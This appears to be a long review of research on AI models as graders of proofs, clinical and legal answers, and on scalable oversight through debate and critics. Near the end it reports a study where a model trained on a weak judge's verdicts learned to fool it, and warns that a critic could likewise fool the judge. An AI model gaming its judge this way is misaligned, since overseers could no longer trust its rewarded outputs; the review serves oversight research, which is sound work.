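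A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, meaning the proof is complete apart from small faults of presentation. The experts passed 67.7% of proofs. All three judges below passed more: GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, DeepSeek-V3 72.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that, of the proofs experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. Together, these figures give each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which are used to calculate d′ and the criterion c.

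| Judge | Flawed proofs failed | Sound proofs failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62% | 9% | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 12% | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 2% | 1.30 | 1.32 |

All three judges have a positive c, so they are biased towards accepting. Llama accepts nearly twice as many flawed proofs as DeepSeek, but their d′ values are too close to tell apart. This suggests that Llama separates flawed proofs from sound ones almost as well but needs much more evidence before it rejects a proof.

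That reading assumes that flawed proofs look no more varied to a judge than sound ones, which is doubtful because flawed proofs range from near misses to nonsense. With the unequal spreads that suited airport screeners, Llama's score falls to 0.62 and DeepSeek's to 1.16. Plotting the judges' graded scores at several pass marks would show which assumption is right.

Asking for a plain pass or fail didn't remove the leniency. The wording of the instructions also made little difference for GPT-5.2 Pro. Gonzalez and colleagues gave it one rubric based on general soundness and another that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. Its grades had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' grades under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. The experts had graded by the general rubric, so we would expect a small drop if the judge followed the stricter one at all.

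Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct some new object, average scores from Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max were 0.36 and 0.30 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 too low, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting steps that any specialist would take for granted. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores would therefore make them less accurate in some fields. Llama and Qwen also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

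Many of the failed proofs had a sound outline but one fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts took marks off for gaps in the argument, while the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an AI judge disagreed with people particularly often about long-winded or nearly complete proofs, although the study included only 11 proof problems.

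Most of the judges in QEDBench are now a year or more behind the best models, so the rates in the table probably overstate how lenient current judges are.

### Does it help to give the judge a marking scheme?

Olympiad graders work from a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step. Two projects from October 2025 found that such material also helps AI graders. ProofGrader tested combinations of reference solutions and marking schemes, and RefGrader built a multi-step grading process around reference solutions.

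A year later, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, confirmed the average gain but also found cases where the extra material made the grading much worse. They created 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs by planting errors in the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators graded each proof from 0 to 7. Fourteen models then graded the proofs either blind, seeing only the problem and the proof, or with full information, which added the reference solution and the marking scheme.

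The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as much as a one-point one. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76. When each model took the most common of 16 grades, full information raised the models' agreement with the human grades by an average of 0.06, a relative increase of 24%. The best blind result was 0.53. Even with full information, no model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education.

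For three of the models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5), full information lowered agreement. The clearest example is a geometry proof that the annotators had marked 2 out of 7. Grading blind, Kimi gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts and listed four errors, including a claim that two lines were perpendicular when they were parallel. With the reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi gave the proof 7 out of 7 all 16 times. It credited the proof with showing that a certain point was the centre of a circle, although when grading blind it had found the steps leading to that claim missing or false.

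Ospanov and colleagues chose this case and five others because they had the largest gaps, so the size of the jump isn't typical. They think the gaps arise because a marking scheme breaks the task into separate items, so the judge awards points for using a certain theorem when it finds the theorem's name, without checking whether an earlier mistake has made the theorem useless. They describe this as a weakness of smaller models, but that doesn't fit Kimi very well, since its successor K2.6 has a trillion parameters.

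The way Ospanov and colleagues made the proofs probably matters more than they acknowledge. Each flawed proof is an edited copy of the reference solution given to the judge, so the two are very similar even where the proof is wrong. The study also tested two Qwen models on ProofGrader's collection of proofs, which language models had written themselves. The table shows how well the two Qwen models agreed with human grades before any extra training.

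| Proofs | Model | Blind | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs with planted errors | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Olympiad proofs with planted errors | Qwen3.5-27B | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Proofs written by language models | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Proofs written by language models | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Full information helped even the smaller Qwen a great deal on proofs that models had written, but with it the model still overmarked proofs with planted errors by an average of 3.2 points out of 7. A marking scheme therefore seems most dangerous when a weak judge grades a wrong proof that closely follows the official solution. Such a proof might come from a student who had learned the official method without understanding it, or from a model trained to get high marks from a judge with a marking scheme.

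### Finding the error and awarding the marks

Some of Ospanov and colleagues' cases directly show a judge failing to weigh a flaw. In one, GPT-5 mini graded a proof that deserved no points and began by defining the wrong graph. When given the marking scheme, it identified the definition as incorrect and noted that two later steps depended on it, but still awarded partial credit for both steps. Its average grade was 5.62. Without the marking scheme, it treated the wrong definition as fatal and gave an average grade of 0.75.

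Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, did the same thing with full information. It graded a proof that deserved no marks, deducting marks for the faulty definition but giving full marks for the steps that relied on it, and the proof's average score was 5.25. In a proof worth 5, it identified an indexing error that broke the argument, but described it as a transcription slip and gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts.

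Repeating the grading doesn't correct errors like these. Gemini gave the same grade all 16 times on 38 of the 48 proofs, and taking the most common grade was no more accurate than grading once.

Ospanov and colleagues had more success with MABGrader, a method that makes a model argue against its initial judgement. The model writes the best defence it can of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how well each defence holds up. For the proof with the faulty definition, Gemini's defence of a 6 relied on the false claim that the proof corrected itself halfway through, while its defence of a 0 needed only the fact that every later step depended on the mistake. MABGrader gave the proof a 0, as the annotators had.

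Across the 48 proofs, the method raised Gemini's agreement with the annotators from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from 1.4 points to 0.3. The method is named after the multi-armed bandit, a procedure it uses to decide which defences to examine again, but this part contributes little. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with the annotators was 0.30 with ordinary grading, 0.56 with five ratings of every defence, and 0.57 with the full procedure.

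Some of the improvement comes from greater strictness. When two defences get equally high ratings, MABGrader picks the lower grade. This rule alone gave the correct grade to the proof with the indexing error, because Gemini had rated the harsh and lenient readings equally convincing. Qwen went from marking 1.8 points too high to about 1 point too low. When generous judges overmark a set of proofs, stricter marking improves the results even if the judges are no better at deciding how much an error matters.

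## Do AI judges see what doctors, lawyers and other professionals see?

A disagreement between professionals and an AI judge about advice to a patient is harder to interpret than one about a proof. A flawed proof is wrong whoever reads it, but professionals judge advice on its tone, its emphasis and whether the patient will understand it, as well as on whether it is correct.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When prompted to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 68% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists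 72%.

Without the instruction to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with experts 64% and 60% of the time in the two fields. A gain of four points equals one question in 25, so this is weak evidence that the instruction helps. GPT-4 agreed more often with members of the public, at 80% in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers trained the model mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, tests that rely on lay raters would make such a judge look better than it is.

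GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The 2026 medical studies used newer models and many more answers, and one matched physicians to questions in their own specialty. Their results range from close agreement to rankings no better than chance, depending largely on what the researchers asked the judges to do.

### An oversight or a difference in taste?

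The reasons people gave in the 2024 study suggest that GPT-4 both missed problems and had different preferences from theirs. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked problems of this kind and justified its choices by repeating details from the answers.

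When judging clarity, the experts liked short, plain answers, partly because too much information can overwhelm a client, whereas GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with the psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%, though this comparison used only a handful of questions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, ran a much larger comparison. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. Then 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. They rated which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. The three general-purpose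 models judged the same pairs. (OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, but outside researchers analysed the results.)

The judges and the physicians generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently. The four systems form six pairs, which makes 30 pairs across the five qualities. The study's average rank correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered 22 of the 30 as the physicians did, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12. Guessing would match the physicians on about 15, and the three judges combined matched them on 14. The physicians placed GPT-5.5's answers last on all five qualities, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness.

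Some of the mismatches mean little. The physicians' accuracy ratings for Claude and Gemini were within one point of each other, with a margin of error of about eight points, so a judge that reversed the two wasn't clearly wrong. The judges' verdicts were also more lopsided than the physicians'. Feng and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the prompt may partly explain it, because it told the judges to call a tie only if two answers were "genuinely indistinguishable". The physicians called about 45% of the comparisons between Claude and Gemini equal on accuracy. The judges also had to answer with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt their performance.

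Comparing rankings can't show whether a judge noticed a mistake in a particular answer. The physicians' votes don't settle that either, because length seems to have influenced them. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. In those, physicians judged it less accurate than its rival more often than the reverse, by 23 percentage points. The gap disappeared when its answer was longer. Longer answers may have contained more correct information, or the physicians may have given credit for length. GPT-5.5 could therefore have missed factual errors in its own answers, or it could have preferred them because they were shorter. Specialists would have to name the errors in the losing answers before anyone could check whether the judge had missed them.

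### Harsh marks and near misses

A marking scheme should make scores depend less on personal taste. For *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models, mostly in earlier published studies. Eight AI judges then marked the answers to five tasks, using the same schemes as the physicians. The table shows how often the three commercial judges came close to the physicians' score, and how often two physicians came close to each other.

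| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19-point scheme) | 28% | 68% | 30% | 67% |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 84% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| Writing consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

No judge reached the physicians' level on all five tasks, and a judge's results on one task poorly predicted its results on another. Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients.

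Strict marking may explain much of the low scores of 28% and 30% on diagnostic reasoning. On that task, two scores count as close if they differ by no more than 10% of full marks. The physicians gave the answers an average of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that marked every answer exactly 15 points lower than the physicians did would score zero on this measure, even though it ranked the answers in the same order and a developer could correct it by adding 15 points. Claude and GPT-5 certainly made other errors too, but the percentages don't separate those errors from harsh marking.

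Some of the comparisons come out differently with kappa. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini's percentage is as high as the physicians', but its kappa is 0.80 and theirs is 0.92. On patient management, all three judges have much lower percentages than the physicians, but their kappas of 0.86 to 0.88 are almost as high as the physicians' 0.90. One reason is that the percentages use the total for each case, while kappa uses the score for each question. The judges also had an advantage because Buckley and colleagues compared them with a score that the physicians had agreed on or averaged, which is less noisy than one physician's score. A judge can therefore reach the level of agreement between physicians without being as good as a physician.

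Neither measure tests fine distinctions, so a judge could do well on both and still be poor at telling the correct diagnosis from a closely related one. For the two diagnosis tasks, the physicians used a scale of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 means the answer includes the correct diagnosis. One measure counts a judge's 5 as agreeing with the physicians' 4. By that measure, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with every physician score of 3, 4 or 5, and the physicians' average on the published cases was about 4.4. The judges' kappas rule out scoring that crude, but they are quadratic weighted kappas, which treat confusing a 4 with a 5 as a very small error.

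### With the answer and without it

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which AI judges missed a distinction that medical experts caught. A medical model diagnosed a baby with duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The experts gave the model's diagnosis 0 out of 1, but AI judges gave it full marks, although their prompt included the correct diagnosis.

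In the study, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, both attempted 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, such as the accuracy of the diagnosis and the reasoning about alternatives. Ajmal M. and colleagues then gave four judges 142 outputs that the experts had scored at 0.25 or below, and counted how many the judges scored at 0.75 or above.

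HuatuoGPT passed all 138 answers that it scored in a usable format, Llama 3.1 8B passed 89%, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 57% and GPT-4o-mini passed 48%. These judges were all small models even when the study appeared, so the rates almost certainly overstate how lenient the best current judges are. Ajmal M. and colleagues also don't report how often the judges passed answers that the experts had approved, so a judge with a low pass rate might be strict about everything.

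As a judge, GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97% of the answers with poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. The prompt contained the correct diagnosis, so the judge could catch most wrong ones by comparing two names. But the prompt had no model answer for the reasoning, so the judge had to know which alternatives a doctor should consider and why.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave their judge much more guidance, and it did far better. Fourteen clinicians helped break the ideal response to each case into separate criteria and link each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or another vetted source. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, decided only whether a response met each criterion. In 1,296 of these decisions, covering one model's responses to 159 cases built from real laboratory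 reports, it matched the majority vote of three senior physicians 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.861. When each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, the average agreement was 92.3% and the average kappa was 0.810.

This is the strongest result for AI judges in medicine, even though the judge was an open-weight model far less capable than the best available. But the clinicians had already done much of the expert work by deciding which findings mattered, which guideline applied and which mistakes were dangerous. The high kappa shows that the judge could recognise these points in a response, not that it would have thought of them itself.

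Specific criteria also seem to make physicians more consistent. In Feng and colleagues' open comparisons, the kappa between physicians ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and was 0.09 for ease of verification. The tasks and scales differ too much for an exact comparison with 0.81, but part of the gap between the two studies must come from asking a narrower question.

The judge's kappa fell to 0.697 on criteria about applying evidence, which cover whether a guideline's rule fits the patient and what conclusion follows. The physicians also agreed least on these criteria, with individual kappas between 0.48 and 0.69. A grader can check a calculation by comparing two numbers, but checking a conclusion means deciding whether the response's wording amounts to what the criterion requires. The clinicians had deliberately distinguished phrases such as "suggestive of", "highly suspicious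 for" and "diagnostic of", and they could reasonably disagree about a response that uses a fourth phrase. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the judge's slightly higher agreement here as a sign that it is better than physicians.

The judge fell below the physicians' average on only one group of criteria, those listing dangerous errors such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result. The difference was small and could be due to chance, but it is worth testing on a larger scale because missing a dangerous error does more harm than missing a mark for completeness.

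Written criteria fix in advance what counts as a good answer, which is why Feng and colleagues prefer direct comparison. Some of the criteria in the laboratory cases required a response to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt had asked only for an interpretation. A response could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose those marks. A judge that agreed perfectly with the physicians about the criteria would deduct the same marks.

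### Grading a legal judgment

There is much less evidence from law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam for a Polish tribunal that settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate reads the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The official exam jury marked the models' drafts, and GPT-4o also marked them, using eight criteria taken from the jury's documents.

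The jury gave GPT-4.1 37 marks out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a Polish model, 8. The pass mark was 50, and fundamental errors would have disqualified all three whatever their scores. GPT-4.1 earned 18 of the 20 marks for the construction of the judgment and none of the 30 for its use of legal provisions. Claude also got zero for legal provisions, and the jury found it had cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 and Claude each got 7 of the 10 marks for language.

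A draft like GPT-4.1's is hard for an AI judge to assess because it looks like a legal judgment but applies the law wrongly. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's assessments often differed from the jury's. They describe sending GPT-4o the criteria, the marking instructions and the draft, but mention no statutes or model solution. One criterion asked whether the draft relied on "existing, necessary and applicable laws". If GPT-4o wasn't given the statutes, it would have had to assess this from memory.

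The same GPT-4o did very well on narrower legal questions. It extracted facts from 101 past cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal and whether the other bidders had received notice of it, and averaged 97.7% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. High accuracy is easier on some of these questions because the answer is nearly always the same, but the contrast still resembles the one in medicine. The model could check a stated requirement, but judging whether a legal argument was sound took knowledge that its instructions didn't supply.

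The grading experiment covers three drafts on a single case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The experiment can't show how well a current model would grade legal work, especially if it were given the statutes. Testing that would require dozens of drafts from several cases, including pairs that differ only in whether they apply a provision correctly.

### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Writing criteria for every case is slow, so Buckley and colleagues tried to teach a judge the physicians' standards from examples. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on one graphics processor, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. They then tested the resulting judge, PrecepTron, on other cases.

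Training raised the share of PrecepTron's scores that were close to the physicians' by 4 to 15 percentage points on each of the five tasks. On three of the tasks, PrecepTron agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61% and its kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. The test answers for that task came from only four other cases, so the gain may not hold for a wider range of illnesses.

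Putting the expertise in the prompt worked less reliably. Adding five scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. A program that searches for better prompts lowered agreement on patient management from 72% to 63%. Both tests used the untrained Qwen model, and a stronger model might make better use of examples.

Buckley and colleagues mainly measured all these methods by their average agreement with physicians and did not test any on close cases. Their results show that average agreement can hide a decline in a judge's ability to tell answers apart. High scores are common in the data, so a judge can learn to give the usual score to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer low and middling scores during training. When they left out this step, agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from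 0.72 to 0.51, which reflects that decline. On the emergency patients, training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

One example suggests that PrecepTron can miss a distinction a specialist would care about. The researchers showed GPT-5 only the opening words of published cases and had PrecepTron mark its diagnoses. One case began with a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5's first three suggestions were an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, and a related rhythm disorder. The correct diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's answer 5 out of 5, the score for including the correct diagnosis.

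Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline verdict and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned leniency from the physicians who supplied its scores. A model trained on a panel's scores picks up the panel's habits, including any errors its members share. It could also pick up finer distinctions if the panel makes them consistently. To test this, physicians could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they name the correct diagnosis or a closely related one, then compare how often the model scores the correct answer higher before and after training.

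## Can a non-expert judge draw expert distinctions with help?

Experts can write criteria like those for the laboratory cases only if they have time for every case and know more than the AI does. Scalable oversight is the study of how a less capable judge, human or AI, can supervise a more capable AI when experts are scarce or know less than the AI. Most methods give the judge help from other AI models, such as a critic that looks for mistakes or two debaters that argue opposite sides.

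This kind of help is hard to test because someone has to know whether the judge reached the right answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) trace the usual solution to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, which Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022 under the name sandwiching. Researchers pick a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the model to try to match the experts, whose answers are treated as correct.

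In a test using research plans, students who had never trained a classifier could question an AI adviser and then decide which plans were sound. Machine-learning researchers would mark their verdicts. Comparing these students with unaided students would show what the adviser added. Comparing them with the adviser alone is just as important, since students who only repeated its opinion would score as well as it did. Kenton and colleagues, like many others, use a cheaper version in which questions with known answers replace the experts and weak models replace the students.

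The questions have to be hard enough that a clever outsider can't look up the answers. GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions described in its name as "Google-Proof", was meant for this. The slides titled *alignment workshop 2023* present it as a way to test debate with judges who are smart and careful but still have to rely on the debaters. GPQA has since become too easy to test the oversight of leading models, because a judge has few errors to catch when a model rarely makes them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists graduate-level science among the subjects that models now handle well.

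### Missing information and missing skill

One judge of the leaky plan may never have seen the sentence about the test images, and a debater can fix that by quoting it. Another may have read it without knowing why it matters, and needs an explanation. But a judge who lacks the skill to see the problem may also be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Part of a skill can sometimes be written down as information, as it was in the few lines of instructions for novice chick sexers. Still, the distinction between information and skill helps explain why debate has worked well in some experiments and poorly in others.

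Kenton and colleagues had four models judge debates on nine sets of two-answer questions. In each debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge could question a single copy, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

For three of the nine sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On these sets, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than with a consultant or with no help. But all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves, so giving them the text was a more effective way to supply the missing information than having debaters pass it on.

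Five other sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden article. Debate still beat consultancy, but that is easy when the consultant is wrong half the time. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when answering alone, Gemma 7B did worse, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's difference could have been chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, though it was no weaker than the debaters. On the ninth set, which used images, debate made no significant difference. These models are now old, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge that can already see everything relevant benefits from a debate only if it can recognise the better argument.

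Judges who lack a skill are also hard to study because the AI on the wrong side has to argue well. In two small pilots, five people who couldn't program tried to work out what a piece of code would produce, with help from one AI adviser or two opposing ones. The judges did so well with a single adviser, without knowing whether it was honest, that the researchers dropped the design. On easy problems the models argued too weakly for wrong answers, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. The judges' high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that non-experts could resist an AI that argued well for a wrong answer.

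### More objections or better judgment?

Kenton and colleagues also tested the more realistic case where the AI argues for the answer it would have chosen. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same on questions without an article and fell on questions about an article hidden from the judges.

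A judge could produce this pattern just by objecting more readily. Suppose one judge rejects 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, while another rejects 40% and 15%. Both have a d-prime of about 0.8. The second catches twice as many errors, but a developer might get the same effect by telling the first to be stricter.

Kenton and colleagues reasonably argue that catching the stronger model's mistakes matters most in training, because rewarding wrong answers reinforces them. So a stricter judge may be worth having even if its resolution is no better. But an experiment shows that debate improves resolution only if the judge catches more errors at the same false-alarm rate, or raises fewer false alarms while catching as many errors.

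### A critic that beats the judge

Elasky and colleagues come closer to showing this. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, wrote whether it agreed and argued for its own position. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

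The critic was free to agree, unlike the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, who had to defend their assigned side. The judge could see the full problem and answer, so any benefit had to come from better checking rather than access to hidden evidence.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. The table's last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the correct verdicts that were reviewed.

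| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
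| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small differences are not. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

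They conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did on its own. The judges in those pairs also checked less once a critic was involved. They tended to summarise the disagreement, whereas the successful judges tested the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the program was supposed to fail.

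Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. It is also unclear how much the successful judges contributed. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if they had copied its verdicts. The transcripts show the judges working through the problems, but the scores don't show that they could overrule a mistaken critic. If an overseer is only as good as its critic, it needs a reason beyond its own judgment to trust that critic.

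The choice of measure matters too. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has a macro-F1 of 0.375 and one that tosses a coin has 0.495, though neither can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. That 12-point difference is nearly as large as the gains in the table, so a higher macro-F1 could mean only that the judge had stopped accepting almost everything.

The separate error rates make that explanation unlikely here. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed roughly flat, so their resolution improved. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B had been too generous without a critic, and with one they mainly changed by rejecting more wrong answers. Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and the biggest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more correct answers.

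A single critique worked as well as the full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the code problems, judges still did worse with two independent consultants than with debate, so the benefit came from having a critic and not just more text. A developer who needs one verdict per answer may only need to have a strong model check the answer once and show the judge the result.

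These experiments didn't train any model on the judge's verdicts, and such training can reward a model for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this in mathematics by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on verdicts from the weaker Flash Lite. When the judge worked alone, the model quickly learned to fool it. With a critic taking part, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But the critic was also being trained, and the paper warns that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

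### People with an AI adviser

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment gave an encouraging result. People who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts.

A later analysis of the transcripts suggests a simpler explanation for some of the success. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, think many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone, even if nobody detected a flaw in the chatbot's reasoning,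 but the advantage would shrink as chatbots came to know everything the person knew. The evidence is only suggestive, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that participants didn't have time to read.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes an experiment designed to make that strategy less useful. The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time before getting help. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before questioning it, half of the participants read arguments that a model had written for both options.

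With help, the participants' accuracy rose to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. They reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong (37.5%), and their overall accuracy implies that they rejected its answer on about 18% of the questions it got right. Those rates give a d-prime of about 0.6 as a rough estimate of their resolution. This overstates their resolution, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

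A judge with a d-prime of only 0.6 can hardly improve on an adviser that is right 75% of the time. Under the usual assumption of bell curves of equal width, the judge's best strategy is to object very rarely, which would raise accuracy only to about 75.3%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect small improvements in oversight, because a method could help people spot errors and barely change it.

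Reading both arguments made people less deferential. On average, they moved towards the AI's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for people who hadn't seen the arguments. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the planned test found no significant benefit.

An unplanned analysis found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. If there was no loss, the four-point overall difference would mean that they caught about 16 percentage points more of the AI's errors, which would be an improvement in resolution. However, a planned test used changes in people's confidence to measure whether the arguments helped them separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and it found no significant effect. The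 unplanned finding is a good reason to run another experiment, but it isn't conclusive.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, the participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

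The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Measured by confidence, the list may have done slight harm, because people who had it moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the others did when it was right, and just as much when it was wrong.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 made poor suggestions, since a model can't easily direct someone to errors it can't find itself. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

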